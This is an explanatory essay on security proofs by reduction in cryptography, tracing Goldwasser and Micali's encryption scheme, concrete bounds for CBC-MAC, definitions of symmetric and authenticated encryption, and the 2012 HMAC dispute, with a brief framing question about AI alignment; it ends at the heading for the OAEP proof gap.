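# Security proofs by reduction as a refereeing standard in cryptography, and whether AI alignment has an equivalent

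## What a security proof by reduction is: Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme of 1982

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages private, and for proving who sent them, when somebody is trying to defeat those methods. A security proof by reduction is a mathematical argument that defeating a particular method is at least as hard as solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. The author supposes that some attack works, assumes nothing about how it works, and shows how to turn it into a fast solution of the hard problem, so there is no need to check the known attacks one by one. If the problem has no fast solution, then no such attack exists.

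Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set the pattern for security proofs by reduction in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, while both were graduate students at Berkeley. Cryptographers came to call the approach provable security. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, estimated that roughly half of academic work in cryptography follows it. Goldwasser and Micali shared the 2012 Turing Award for this and related work. But Rogaway (2004) points out in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that no single paper brought definitions and proofs into the field, and that Manuel Blum with Micali, and Andrew Yao, were doing similar work on generating random-looking bits at almost the same time.

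Proofs by reduction are also of interest in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers there, like cryptographers, have to argue that a system will hold up under conditions nobody has yet tried. Cryptographers have had four decades of practice with proofs by reduction, but it is far from obvious what a referee in alignment should ask to see.

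A paper in this format has five parts. The *definition* of security is a *security game*, a written procedure that fixes what an attacker, called the *adversary*, may do and when it wins. The adversary can be any algorithm within stated limits on its running time and on the questions it may ask. The paper also contains the *scheme* itself and a *hardness assumption*, an unproved claim that some problem has no feasible solution. The *theorem* is that, if the assumption holds, no adversary wins the game noticeably more often than it would by guessing. The proof is a *reduction*, a method that turns any adversary that does win noticeably more often into an algorithm that solves the problem assumed to be infeasible.

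The assumption is in the list because nobody knew how to prove unconditionally that a cipher resists every fast attack. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, had too few results to support such a proof. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, the journal version of their paper, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) remarked that the field had not yet shown that even one natural problem in the notoriously difficult NP-complete class takes more than linear time.

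### What a paper offered as evidence before 1982

Public-key encryption was then six years old. Diffie and Hellman, in *New Directions in Cryptography*, had proposed in 1976 that a user could publish an encryption key and keep the matching decryption key secret, so that strangers could write to one another privately without first meeting to agree on a secret. For this they needed a trapdoor function, which anyone can compute but only the holder of some extra information can undo. They had no example to give. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, supplied one in 1978, and cryptographers still call it RSA after their initials. The public key is a pair of numbers (e, n), where n is the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message, written as a number M, the sender raises M to the power e, divides by n and keeps only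 the remainder. (Arithmetic "modulo n" means exactly this habit of keeping the remainder.)

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were candid about the security of RSA, but their case for it was thin. Anyone who can factor n can decrypt, so the scheme is secure only if factoring is hard. They did not know whether someone could undo the e-th power without factoring n. In their 1978 article they wrote that they felt "reasonably confident" that this was intractable, and that it might be possible to prove that any general method of breaking the scheme would yield a factoring algorithm.

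At the time, cryptographers worked in a cycle that Rogaway (2012) describes in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*. Somebody recognised a problem, devised a scheme, waited to see whether interesting attacks turned up, then revised the scheme and tried again. People trusted a scheme because clever people had failed to break it. This habit lasted for some years after 1982. When Rogaway set out in the early 1990s to learn what Kerberos, a login service from MIT, was supposed to achieve, one of the documents was a play in four acts. In it, a developer called Athena keeps refining a protocol and a friendly critic called Euripides keeps breaking it, until Euripides has no more complaints and the design is finished.

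One earlier result did look like a proof. In 1979 Michael Rabin showed that for the variant of RSA with e = 2, where encryption is squaring, anyone who can take square roots modulo n can also factor n. Take n = 77, and suppose a box returns a square root of any square modulo 77. We secretly pick a random number, say 2, and give the box its square, 4. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots, namely 2, 75, 9 and 68 (9 squared is 81, which leaves 4). The box receives only the 4, so its answer doesn't depend on which root we picked, and half the time it returns 9 or 68. If it returns 9, then 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77. If it returns 68, then 68 − 2 = 66 shares the factor 11 with 77.

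Rabin's argument is already a correct reduction, but Goldwasser and Micali objected that it leaves some messages unprotected. It needs a box that works on squares of randomly chosen numbers, and real messages are not random numbers. Suppose an eavesdropper has a box that recovers only messages in English. Given the square of an English sentence, the box returns that sentence, which whoever squared it already knew. Given the square of a random number, it returns nothing, because almost certainly none of the roots is English. The box can therefore read English messages without helping anyone factor, so Rabin's theorem does not rule it out.

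Their other objection was that a function can be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. When the prime is large, there is no known fast way to find the exponent from the result. But the even exponents give 2, 4 and 1, which are exactly the squares modulo 7. Testing whether a number is a square modulo a prime is quick, so anyone can tell whether the secret exponent is even or odd. Goldwasser and Micali cared about leaks this small because they wanted a way to play poker over the telephone. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had proposed a protocol for that, and Richard Lipton had pointed out that it leaked one bit of information about hidden cards.

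### The scheme, with small numbers

Their own scheme uses the leak in that last example. Telling squares from non-squares is easy modulo a prime but appears to be very hard modulo a product of two unknown primes.

N is still 77 = 7 × 11. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. A number is a square modulo 77, or a *quadratic residue*, exactly when it is a square modulo both 7 and 11. Anyone who knows the factors can check this quickly. Someone who doesn't know them can still compute the Jacobi symbol, which is −1 when the number is a square modulo just one of the two primes, and +1 when it is a square modulo both or neither. The symbol therefore identifies only some of the non-squares. Sixty numbers below 77 share no factor with it. Thirty of them have symbol +1, of which fifteen are squares. Deciding which of these thirty are squares is the *quadratic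 residuosity problem*. From here on, "non-residue" means one of the fifteen non-squares with symbol +1.

The receiver publishes N = 77 and the non-residue y = 6, which is not a square modulo either 7 or 11. To send a bit b, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N and sends y^b × r², modulo N. The sender therefore encrypts 0 as a random square and 1 as 6 times a random square.

| Random r | Ciphertext for bit 0 | Ciphertext for bit 1 |
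|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 54 |
| 5 | 25 | 73 |

To decrypt, the receiver divides the ciphertext by 7 and checks whether the remainder is a square modulo 7. The ciphertext 4 leaves 4, a square, so the bit is 0. The ciphertext 24 leaves 3, which is not a square, so the bit is 1. With primes of a hundred digits nobody can list the squares, but the receiver can raise the remainder to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo the prime p, which gives 1 for a square and −1 otherwise. For p = 7 the power is 3. The cube of 4 is 64, which leaves 1 when divided by 7, and the cube of 3 is 27, which leaves 6, the same as −1 modulo 7.

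The receiver has to choose y carefully. Had the receiver published 3, which is a square modulo 11 but not modulo 7, every encryption of a 1 would have Jacobi symbol −1 and any eavesdropper could read the message. The scheme is also wasteful, since each bit of the message becomes a number as long as N, but the extra length allows many possible ciphertexts for each bit. There are fifteen per bit with N = 77, and more than 10^199 with two primes near 10^100.

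### The game

Goldwasser and Micali described two cooperating attackers, a "message-finder" and a "line-tapper". Later authors merge them into one adversary, which plays a game against a *challenger*. The challenger generates the keys and gives the adversary the public one, so the adversary can encrypt any message it likes throughout the game. The adversary names two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one by a coin toss, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext. The adversary must then say which message was encrypted.

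An adversary that tosses a coin is right half the time, so success has to be measured by how much better than that it does. The *advantage* is the probability that the adversary answers "second message" when the ciphertext contains the second message, minus the probability that it gives the same answer when the ciphertext contains the first. An adversary that only guesses has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. If it answers "second message" 51% of the time when that is correct and 50% of the time when it is not, its advantage is 0.01. The 1982 paper already uses the phrase "ε advantage", where ε is a small positive number, in a slightly different role. In *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Reyzin writes the one-bit version as two experiments that differ only in the line where the challenger encrypts a 0 or a 1. A scheme is secure if the advantage of every polynomial-time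 adversary shrinks towards zero as the keys grow. An adversary is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

Rogaway calls a definition strong when the adversary's job looks easy, and by that measure this one is very strong. The adversary chooses two messages and only has to detect some difference between their encryptions; it doesn't need to recover a message or a key.

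### The reduction, and where it gets the non-residue

Suppose an adversary A can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with advantage ε. The reduction is an algorithm B that uses A to solve the residuosity problem. B receives N, without its factors, and a number x with symbol +1, and must decide whether x is a square. It multiplies x by the square of a random number, which doesn't change whether it is a square or a non-residue, and passes the result to A as a ciphertext under the public key (N, y). This ciphertext is an ordinary encryption of 0 if x is a square and of 1 if x is a non-residue. A's input is the same as in the real game, so A still has advantage ε, and B, by repeating A's answer, solves the residuosity problem with the same advantage.

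The sketch does not explain how B obtains y, the non-residue that the public key must contain. The receiver knows the factors and can check a candidate, but B does not know them, and recognising a non-residue is the problem B is supposed to solve. Publishing a non-residue might also help attackers, in which case the hardness of the original problem would not guarantee that the scheme is secure.

Goldwasser and Micali solved both problems with one construction. B draws 20 random numbers with symbol +1. Half of all such numbers are non-residues, so the chance that none of the 20 is one is 1 in 1,048,576. B cannot identify the non-residues, so it tries each candidate z in turn as the public key. It runs A on many random squares and records how often A answers "1". Then it draws 20 further numbers, multiplies each by many random squares, and runs A on the products. If the further number is a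 square, the products are also random squares, and A's rate of answering "1" stays the same apart from sampling error. If the rate moves by more than that, the number must be a non-residue, and B has both a certified non-residue and a public key for which A can distinguish squares from non-residues. If none of the 20 numbers moves the rate, B goes on to the next candidate.

A bad candidate does no harm. When z happens to be a square, A is working with a nonsensical public key and may behave in any way. But a shift in its answers would still separate squares from non-residues, and B can use it. Goldwasser and Micali added that if A worked for only 1% of the possible non-residues, B would only need to draw a larger batch of candidates.

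The 1984 paper assumes only that no efficient method classifies *every* number correctly for a non-negligible share of the moduli N. Goldwasser and Micali therefore also had to show that an algorithm with a small advantage on average yields one that is almost always right on every input. They called this collecting a stochastic advantage, and it again relies on random multiplication. To classify x, the new algorithm multiplies it by many random squares, feeds all the products to A, and compares the rate of "1" answers with A's rate on numbers known to be squares. With the inequality they used, an advantage of 1% requires about four million runs for each estimated rate to be reliable with 99% confidence. It follows that residuosity for a given N is either hard almost everywhere or easy everywhere, so a hard N has no large pocket of easy cases for an attacker to exploit. Rabin's scheme lacked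 this protection for messages of a special form.

The proof assumes that the quadratic residuosity problem is hard. Gauss discussed the problem in 1801, and in 1984 nobody had an efficient method for solving it when the factors of the modulus are secret. A fast factoring method would solve it, but a fast method for solving it is not known to give a fast way to factor, so the scheme might be breakable even if factoring is hard. Goldwasser and Micali knew this and mentioned another building block, from their work with Po Tong, for which breaking the resulting scheme is equivalent to factoring.

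### From one bit to a thousand

Real messages have more than one bit, and the sender encrypts them bit by bit. An adversary might notice something about the whole string that cannot be detected from any single position. The argument that rules this out is now called the *hybrid argument*.

Suppose the adversary A distinguishes encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111. Changing one bit at a time gives the sequence 000, 100, 110, 111. B can use the public key to produce as many encryptions of each string as it likes, so it can estimate how often A answers "1" on each. If the rates are 40%, 41%, 45% and 46%, the total gap of 6 points is spread over three steps, so at least one step must account for 2 points or more. Here the largest jump is 4 points, between 100 and 110. These strings differ only in the middle bit, so B encrypts a 1 for the first position and a 0 for the last, and puts its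 unknown number x in the middle. If x is a square, A receives an encryption of 100, and if not, an encryption of 110. A answers "1" slightly more often in the second case, so B can use A's answers to recognise squares slightly better than by guessing.

For messages of L bits the walk has at most L steps, so an adversary with advantage ε guarantees only that some step has size at least ε/L. An advantage of 1% on messages of 1,000 bits yields an advantage of just 1 in 100,000 against the assumption. (Goldwasser and Micali's own figure is somewhat lower, a success rate of ε/5L above one half, because B has only estimates of the rates.) To promise users that no adversary has an advantage of 1% or more, one therefore has to trust that nobody can recognise squares even 1 part in 100,000 better than by guessing. If somebody could, the amplification of the previous section would still turn that edge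 into a near-certain method, but it would take about four trillion runs of the adversary instead of four million.

The 1984 theorem does not distinguish between these cases, because a trillion-fold slowdown still counts as efficient if it grows polynomially with the key length. Theorems that give the loss as an explicit number became common only in the 1990s. For many years, cryptographers also went on using the method of crossing a large gap in small steps, each with its own bound, in proofs that move through sequences of games.

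### How the definition earned its place

Any encryption method that always produces the same ciphertext for the same message loses the game, and showing this needs no theorem. Take RSA with n = 77 and e = 7, and let the adversary name the messages 2 and 3. It encrypts both itself, gets 51 and 31, and checks which one matches the ciphertext it receives. Its advantage is 1, and it has not had to factor n or find a flaw in the mathematics. Goldwasser and Micali noted that plain RSA, like every other deterministic public-key scheme, therefore fails their definition. Practitioners later learned that public-key encryption must be randomised, often, as Rogaway observes, without any mention of where the lesson came from.

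People who encrypt their mail care whether an eavesdropper learns anything about it, so a game about telling apart two messages of the eavesdropper's choosing can seem artificial. Goldwasser and Micali answered this objection with a second definition, *semantic security*, which compares games. In one, the challenger draws a message at random from a known distribution and the adversary must guess some fact about it, such as its first letter, without seeing any ciphertext. In another, the adversary first picks which fact to guess and then receives an encryption of the message. The scheme is semantically secure if no feasible adversary does better in the second game than is possible in the first. For example, if nine messages in ten begin with "Dear", an adversary can guess the opening word correctly 90% of the time without the ciphertext, and seeing the ciphertext must not help any feasible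 adversary reach 91%. Claude Shannon had required the same of ciphers in the 1940s, but against eavesdroppers with unlimited computing power.

The two definitions look very different, but the 1984 paper proves that any scheme meeting the game definition is semantically secure. Suppose an algorithm C, given an encryption of m, guesses the fact f(m) more often than a blind guesser could. Let μ be any fixed message. If C behaved the same way on encryptions of practically every message as on encryptions of μ, its output would not depend on the message, and it could not beat a blind guess. So for a noticeable share of messages m, C gives some answer more often, or less often, on encryptions of m than on encryptions of μ. An attacker can then name m and μ in the game, run C on the ciphertext, and check whether that answer comes out. This wins with a real advantage, which contradicts the assumption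 that the scheme meets the game definition.

Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) proved the opposite implication in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, showing that Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions and a third by Yao are equivalent. Roughly, if only two messages are possible, an adversary who can tell them apart learns which one was sent. Micali and colleagues took the equivalence as evidence that the field had found the right formalisation. That seems fair, though three equivalent definitions can all have the same flaw. The practical gain is easier to defend, because a cryptographer who proves the simple statement about two messages has also proved the one that users care about.

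The definition also became more general between the two versions of the paper. In 1982 it covered only yes-or-no facts about the message that are easy to compute, and the proof for such facts assumed that all messages are equally likely. By 1984 it covered any function of the message, including functions that no computer can evaluate, and any distribution of messages. Rogaway argues that precise definitions are useful even without proofs, partly because a clear statement of the goal is often enough to show how a scheme fails to meet it.

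They also show what a theorem leaves out. Goldwasser and Micali state that their adversary is a passive eavesdropper. Their scheme is not secure against a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, in which the adversary can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it must break. Suppose the target is 24. The adversary multiplies it by 9, the square of 3, and gets 216, which leaves 62 modulo 77, a different number that hides the same bit. It asks for the decryption of 62 and learns that the bit is 1. The theorem remains true, since its game doesn't allow decryption requests. In their closing remarks, Goldwasser and Micali listed active attackers of this kind as a problem that calls for other schemes.

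### Two idealised models

The security proof for Goldwasser and Micali's scheme assumes only that one well-defined problem, quadratic residuosity, is hard. Most schemes in daily use also contain components whose security isn't based on such a problem, and cryptographers often prove these schemes secure in an idealised setting.

A hash function is a public function that condenses a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string. In the *random oracle model*, the proof replaces the hash function with a perfectly random function. All parties, including the adversary, can use this function only by submitting an input and receiving the output.

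A block cipher, such as DES or its successor AES, is a keyed function that reversibly scrambles fixed-length blocks. A proof in the *ideal cipher model* replaces the cipher with a separate, perfectly random reversible scrambling for each key, which all parties can query in both directions.

In both models the reduction is much more powerful because it can see every query the adversary makes. However, the theorem then covers only adversaries that treat the component as a black box. A real hash function is a short public program whose code an attacker can read.

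## Bounds with numbers: the CBC-MAC proof of 1994

Goldwasser and Micali's theorem is about how the advantage of every polynomial-time adversary shrinks towards zero as keys get longer. But DES, the American standard cipher of the time, has a fixed key length of 56 bits and a fixed block length of 64 bits. Trying all 2^56 keys therefore takes a fixed number of steps, which complexity theory counts as constant time, the most efficient class. By this asymptotic definition, DES was insecure from the day it was published. So was AES, although trying the 2^128 keys of its smallest version is far beyond any computer.

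Rogaway remembers learning as a graduate student that cryptographic theory did not deal with block ciphers. Block ciphers did not rest on a hard mathematical problem, and theorists assumed that anything built from them would lack a foundation too. After moving from MIT to IBM, he and Mihir Bellare wanted to prove something about a scheme that uses DES. At first they thought DES's fixed key and block sizes made this impossible, but they soon saw that a reduction works without growing keys. It turns an adversary against the scheme into an adversary against the cipher, which requires only a measure of how well each adversary does.

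They therefore gave each adversary a number, its advantage, and set no threshold separating secure ciphers from insecure ones. In the game for a block cipher, the adversary submits blocks to a box, which returns either their encryptions under a secret random key or the outputs of a random permutation, a reversible scrambling chosen at random. The adversary guesses which kind of box it has. Its advantage is again the difference between how often it answers "cipher" in the two cases. Each budget of t computing steps and q queries has a best achievable advantage. t and q are counted separately because a designer can limit q, by changing the key after a million messages, but can't limit how long an attacker's computers run.

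Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, explained why this mattered outside theory. Practitioners need to know how many cycles of computation a scheme withstands and how long its keys must be, and they can't work out either from the words "polynomial" and "negligible".

### CBC-MAC and the forgery game

The scheme was a *message authentication code*, or MAC, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags don't match.

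For CBC-MAC (the letters stand for cipher block chaining) the sender cuts the message into blocks and encrypts the first one. The sender then combines the result with the second block by XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, and encrypts again. This continues to the end of the message, and the last output is the tag. Suppose the blocks have only three bits, so that they are the numbers 0 to 7, and the secret key selects this permutation:

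| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

For the message (1, 6), the cipher turns the first block, 1, into 3. XORing 3 with the second block, 6, gives 5 (in binary, 011 XOR 110 = 101). The cipher turns 5 into 2, which is the tag.

Banks relied on CBC-MAC, and American and international standards prescribed it. But Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (1994) pointed out in *The Security of Cipher Block Chaining* that, as far as anyone had shown, CBC-MAC with DES could be worthless even if DES was an excellent cipher, because the chaining might interact badly with the cipher's internal structure. They adapted their definition of security from work on digital signatures by Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest. The adversary requests tags for messages of its choice, and may base each request on the earlier answers. It wins if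 it produces a valid tag for any message whose tag it has not requested, even a meaningless one.

An adversary can win this game against CBC-MAC if messages may differ in length. With the toy cipher, the adversary requests the tag of the one-block message 1, which is 3, and then the tag of the one-block message 3, which is 0. It then knows that the two-block message (1, 0) has the tag 0, because the cipher maps the first block to 3, XOR with the second block leaves 3, and the cipher maps 3 to 0. The theorem therefore covers only messages of one fixed length.

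Repairs for this were easy to get wrong. Bellare and colleagues showed how to forge against one that appends the length as a final block. The 1994 paper also mentioned a "two-step MAC" for messages of varying length. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway withdrew it in the journal version, *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code* (2000), after Petrank and Rackoff pointed out that it does not work.

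### The theorem and its reduction

Let l be the block length, q the number of messages (including the forgery) and m the number of blocks in each. The journal version proves, as long as qm is at most 2^((l+1)/2), that

chance of forgery ≤ (best advantage against the cipher) + (2q²m² + 1)/2^l.

The first term on the right allows qm queries to the cipher and about as much time as the forger takes.

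The reduction is an algorithm B that receives a box and must decide whether it holds the cipher or a random permutation. B runs the forger and answers each request for a tag by chaining calls to the box. When the forger outputs a forgery, B checks it with the box and answers "cipher" if the tag is valid. If the box holds the cipher, the forger is attacking the real CBC-MAC, so B answers "cipher" exactly as often as the forger succeeds. If the box holds a random permutation, B answers "cipher" only as often as the forger succeeds against CBC-MAC built on a random permutation. B's advantage is the difference between the two rates. It remains to prove that forgery in the second case almost never works, even for an adversary with unlimited computing power.

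Bellare and colleagues first replaced the permutation with a random function, which returns a fresh random string for every new input. As long as no two chains collide, every tag is a fresh random string and doesn't help a forger. After n blocks, the next one causes a collision with probability at most 3n/2^l. Summed over all qm blocks, this is at most 1.5q²m²/2^l. A random function also occasionally gives the same output for two different inputs, which a permutation never does, and allowing for that adds another 0.5q²m²/2^l. Guessing a tag blindly succeeds with probability 1/2^l. These three terms add up to the fraction in the theorem.

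The 1994 paper had a slightly weaker fraction, which Bellare restated in 1999 as (3q²m² + 1)/2^l. Counting the accidents was the hard part, and Bellare and colleagues warned in 1994 that it "seems quite susceptible to specious arguments". Rogaway writes that later ideas have made the proof easy.

### The same billion messages under AES and under a 64-bit cipher

Rogaway's example is a billion 1-kilobyte messages under AES. A billion is about 2^30, and a kilobyte is 2^6 blocks of 16 bytes, so qm is about 2^36. The fraction is then 2 × 2^72/2^128, or 2^-55, which is about 1 in 36 quadrillion. (The 1994 constant gives 2^-54.4.) If someone could forge a tag 1% of the time under these conditions, the reduction would distinguish AES from a random permutation with an advantage of almost 1%, which would be a major discovery about AES.

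With a 64-bit cipher such as DES, a one-kilobyte message is 2^7 blocks and qm is 2^37. The fraction becomes 2 × 2^74/2^64, or 2,048. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound carries no information. The theorem also does not apply, because qm exceeds its limit of 2^32.5. The users would have to change the key after about 2.4 million such messages to reduce the fraction to 1%, and after about 24,000 to reduce it to one in a million.

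The weakness at 64 bits is partly real. Preneel and van Oorschot, and independently Krawczyk, had found a forgery that exploits the accidental collisions the proof counts. In the journal version's variant, the adversary requests tags for many messages that have different first blocks, random second blocks and identical remaining blocks. If two tags agree, the two chains must have had the same value after the second block. The adversary XORs the same string into the second block of both messages, and the chains still match. It then requests the tag of one altered message and presents it as the tag of the other. When the tag is the whole last block, this succeeds with probability at least 0.316q(q − 1)/2^l. For a billion messages, that is about 2% with a 64-bit cipher and about 2^-70 with AES.

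The attack's success probability and the bound both grow with the square of the number of messages, so nobody can improve that part of the theorem. They differ by a factor of about 6m², or 26,000 in the AES example, and the true chance of forgery lies in between. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses little advantage and little time in turning an attack on the scheme into an attack on the assumption. A loose reduction costs money, as Bellare explained in 1999, because the designer has to choose longer keys to get the same assurance, and the scheme runs more slowly.

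### Ranking definitions by what they lose

Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, applied the same bookkeeping to encryption under a shared secret key, and also to the definitions themselves. Without a public key the adversary cannot encrypt anything, so the game has to supply a box that encrypts for it. They compared four definitions:

| Definition | What the adversary does |
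|---|---|
| Left-or-right | Submits many pairs of messages. The box encrypts the left message every time or the right one every time, and the adversary must tell which. |
| Real-or-random | Submits many messages. The box encrypts either these or random strings of the same length, and the adversary must tell which. |
| Find-then-guess | Uses an encryption box, then names one pair of messages and must tell which of the two a single ciphertext contains. |
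| Semantic security | Must use the ciphertext to guess some fact about the message better than it could without it. |

All four definitions are equivalent by the standard of polynomial time, but not when the bounds have explicit numbers. A proof in the left-or-right or real-or-random sense gives the other three with almost no loss in the bound. Going from find-then-guess to left-or-right takes a hybrid argument over all the messages, which weakens the bound by a factor of up to the number of messages.

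A contrived scheme shows that the loss can be real. Suppose a cipher has a one-in-a-million chance of sending each message unencrypted. A find-then-guess adversary has only one ciphertext to work on, so its advantage is about one in a million. A left-or-right adversary that submits a million pairs has a 63% chance of receiving at least one message unencrypted. Bellare and colleagues proved that no reduction can avoid the loss, and recommended proving schemes secure in one of the stronger senses.

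They then analysed the usual ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher. In CBC encryption the sender chains the blocks as in CBC-MAC but starts from a random block and transmits every output. In counter mode the sender encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on and XORs the results with the message. For n blocks in total, an attacker's advantage against CBC encryption is at most twice the advantage against the cipher plus (n² − n)/2^l. Counter mode has the same bound without the second term. Bellare and colleagues found attacks that match these bounds up to a constant, and concluded that counter mode is the most secure.

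That ranking depends on how one models the cipher. The counter mode bound compares the cipher with a random function, and the CBC bound compares it with a random permutation. A block cipher is a permutation, and converting the first measure into the second adds n(n − 1)/2^(l+1). The counter mode bound counts the cipher's advantage twice, so it gains the same term that the CBC bound already has, and the two guarantees are the same for AES or DES.

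### What the 1997 definition left out

The theorems about these schemes cover only privacy. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the received message. Someone who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can therefore change it without decrypting anything. Bellare and colleagues knew that none of the schemes withstands a chosen-ciphertext attack, which they had defined for all four notions. But they still thought protection against tampering should come from a separate tool, a MAC. Rogaway recalls that they never consciously decided this, because they "didn't see any alternative". If someone in the mid-1990s had shown him an encryption scheme that also guaranteed authenticity, he might have advised them not to call it encryption.

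Users thought differently. The designers of Kerberos, for example, assumed that decryption would reject an altered ciphertext. Network engineers needed to protect message headers that must stay unencrypted so that routers can read them. Programmers kept getting the random starting values wrong, often by following the false advice that a simple counter would do for CBC encryption.

Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and his colleagues rebuilt the definition around these needs. *Authenticated encryption with associated data* takes a key, a message, the data that is sent unencrypted, and a *nonce*, a value such as a counter that the sender uses only once with each key. Decryption returns either the message or a symbol for "invalid". In the game the adversary has an encryption box and a decryption box. Either both are genuine, or the first returns random bits and the second always answers "invalid".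 The adversary must tell which is the case. It may not repeat a nonce when encrypting or ask for the decryption of a ciphertext that the first box gave it. An adversary who can alter a ciphertext without detection wins, because only the genuine decryption box would accept the altered ciphertext.

Encryption in this sense is deterministic. The rule about nonces is all that remains of Goldwasser and Micali's lesson that encryption must be random, and programmers find that rule much easier to follow. TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, allows only this kind of encryption for its data. Cryptographers replaced the definition because it did not describe what people use encryption for. No theorem from 1997 had turned out to be false, and a referee who checked every line of the proofs would have found no errors.

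### The HMAC dispute of 2012

In the next case the definition was right, but cryptographers disagreed about the number. HMAC is a MAC that uses a hash function instead of a block cipher, and many internet protocols depend on it. The sender hashes one key with the message, then hashes another key with the result. Hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 process a message block by block with a *compression function*, which updates an internal state of c bits (128 for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1).

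Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk gave a proof for HMAC in 1996, but it assumed that finding two messages with the same hash is hard even when the starting state is secret. Attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 refuted that assumption. Bellare's *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (2006) assumes only that the compression function is hard to tell from a random function. Its main theorem applies to NMAC, a simpler relative of HMAC. For q messages of up to m blocks, the main term of the bound is about q² × m × δ, where δ is the advantage of a certain adversary against the compression function.

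The dispute was about the size of δ. This adversary needs two messages that are likely to have the same hash. It can get them by running the attack on NMAC, but then it takes as long as that attack. Bellare's proof also contained a shortcut. Some pair of messages is the most likely to collide, so there is a program that has this pair written into it and only has to hash two messages. Nobody knows how to find the pair, but the 1994 approach defines the best advantage as a maximum over all programs with a given budget, including programs that nobody can write down. Theorists call this the *non-uniform* model.

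Bellare then assumed that the best attack on the compression function is to guess keys, which gives a program with m steps an advantage of about m/2^c. The main term becomes q²m²/2^c and reaches 1 at q = 2^(c/2)/m. For SHA-1 and messages of up to 2^20 blocks, the theorem seemed to justify security up to about 2^60 queries.

In February 2012 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes posted a paper that called this a "fundamental flaw". Koblitz and Menezes (2019) give a simple version of the argument in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. If the maximum includes programs that nobody can find, it also includes attacks on the compression function that nobody can find, and these are much better than guessing keys. For example, there is some input block for which the fifth output bit is 1 for slightly more than half of all keys. A program with this block built in queries it and answers "compression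 function" if the fifth bit is 1. The imbalance is about what chance would produce in 2^c coin tosses, so the program has an advantage of roughly 2^(-c/2). With SHA-1 this raises δ from 2^-140 to 2^-80, and the main term then reaches 1 after only 2^30 queries.

Bernstein's slides *The HMAC brawl* (2012) document the replies. Bellare objected to the word "flaw". Yehuda Lindell wrote that "there is actually no error", since the proof is valid in the non-uniform model, and that Koblitz and Menezes appeared to be unfamiliar with that model. Jonathan Katz shared other researchers' concern about Menezes's upcoming invited talk at Eurocrypt on the series of papers criticising provable security. By mid-March Koblitz and Menezes had changed their wording to a "fundamental defect from a practice-oriented standpoint", and the published version, *Another look at HMAC* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013), keeps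 the word "defect".

Lindell was right about the theorem, which nobody has refuted. Katz's remark, at least as Bernstein quoted it, did not bear on the mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes were right about the number, and Bellare accepted this in the 2014 revision of his paper. He wrote there that his earlier conjectures had been over-optimistic, and he based his new estimates on the version of the reduction that actually runs the attack. For messages of up to 2^20 blocks, the different estimates come out as follows:

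| Number of queries | SHA-1 | MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare, 2006 estimate | 2^60 | 2^44 |
| The same theorem with unfindable attacks, Koblitz and Menezes | at most 2^30 | at most 2^22 |
| Bellare, 2014 estimate | about 2^47 | about 2^36 |
| Best known attack on NMAC | about 2^70 | about 2^54 |

The 2014 estimate assumes that the attacker's computing time is about equal to the number of queries. If the attacker can compute for 2^80 steps, the figure for SHA-1 falls back to 2^30. These results did not produce an attack on HMAC itself.

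Koblitz and Menezes also objected to the common argument that the non-uniform model makes a theorem stronger because it covers more adversaries. It makes the theorem's assumption stronger too, since the compression function must then resist even attacks that nobody can find, and nobody knows how to test that. Bernstein traced the trouble to the 1994 measure of insecurity. By that measure, a fast program exists that breaks AES with an advantage of about 2^-64, far more than the 2^-128 or so that Bellare and Rogaway had conjectured. He considered several ways of repairing the measure and found that each would invalidate many published proofs. Koblitz and Menezes thought the damage was smaller. They searched the literature and found only three other cases in which someone had misread a non-uniform proof, two of which went back to Bellare's paper.

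The critics had themselves claimed a better bound for NMAC, without the factor q. Pietrzak (2013), in *A Closer Look at HMAC*, refuted the claim with an attack showing that the factor is unavoidable. Koblitz and Menezes (2014), in *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár*, admitted the error, which they had removed before publication. They also objected that the Crypto paper called its bound "basically tight". They agreed that the bound was optimal, in that nobody could improve it without a stronger assumption, but wrote that a reduction losing a factor of q times the message length is not tight. They found several such mistakes in the abstract and introduction and concluded that the referees should have caught them, since referees who cannot check every proof can at least read the first pages carefully.

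## A gap that review missed for six years: the OAEP proof

The HMAC dispute was about the size of a number in a true theorem. OAEP, a way of encrypting with RSA, had a more basic problem. Between 1994 and 2000, researchers, companies and standards bodies relied on a security theorem for it that nobody had proved.

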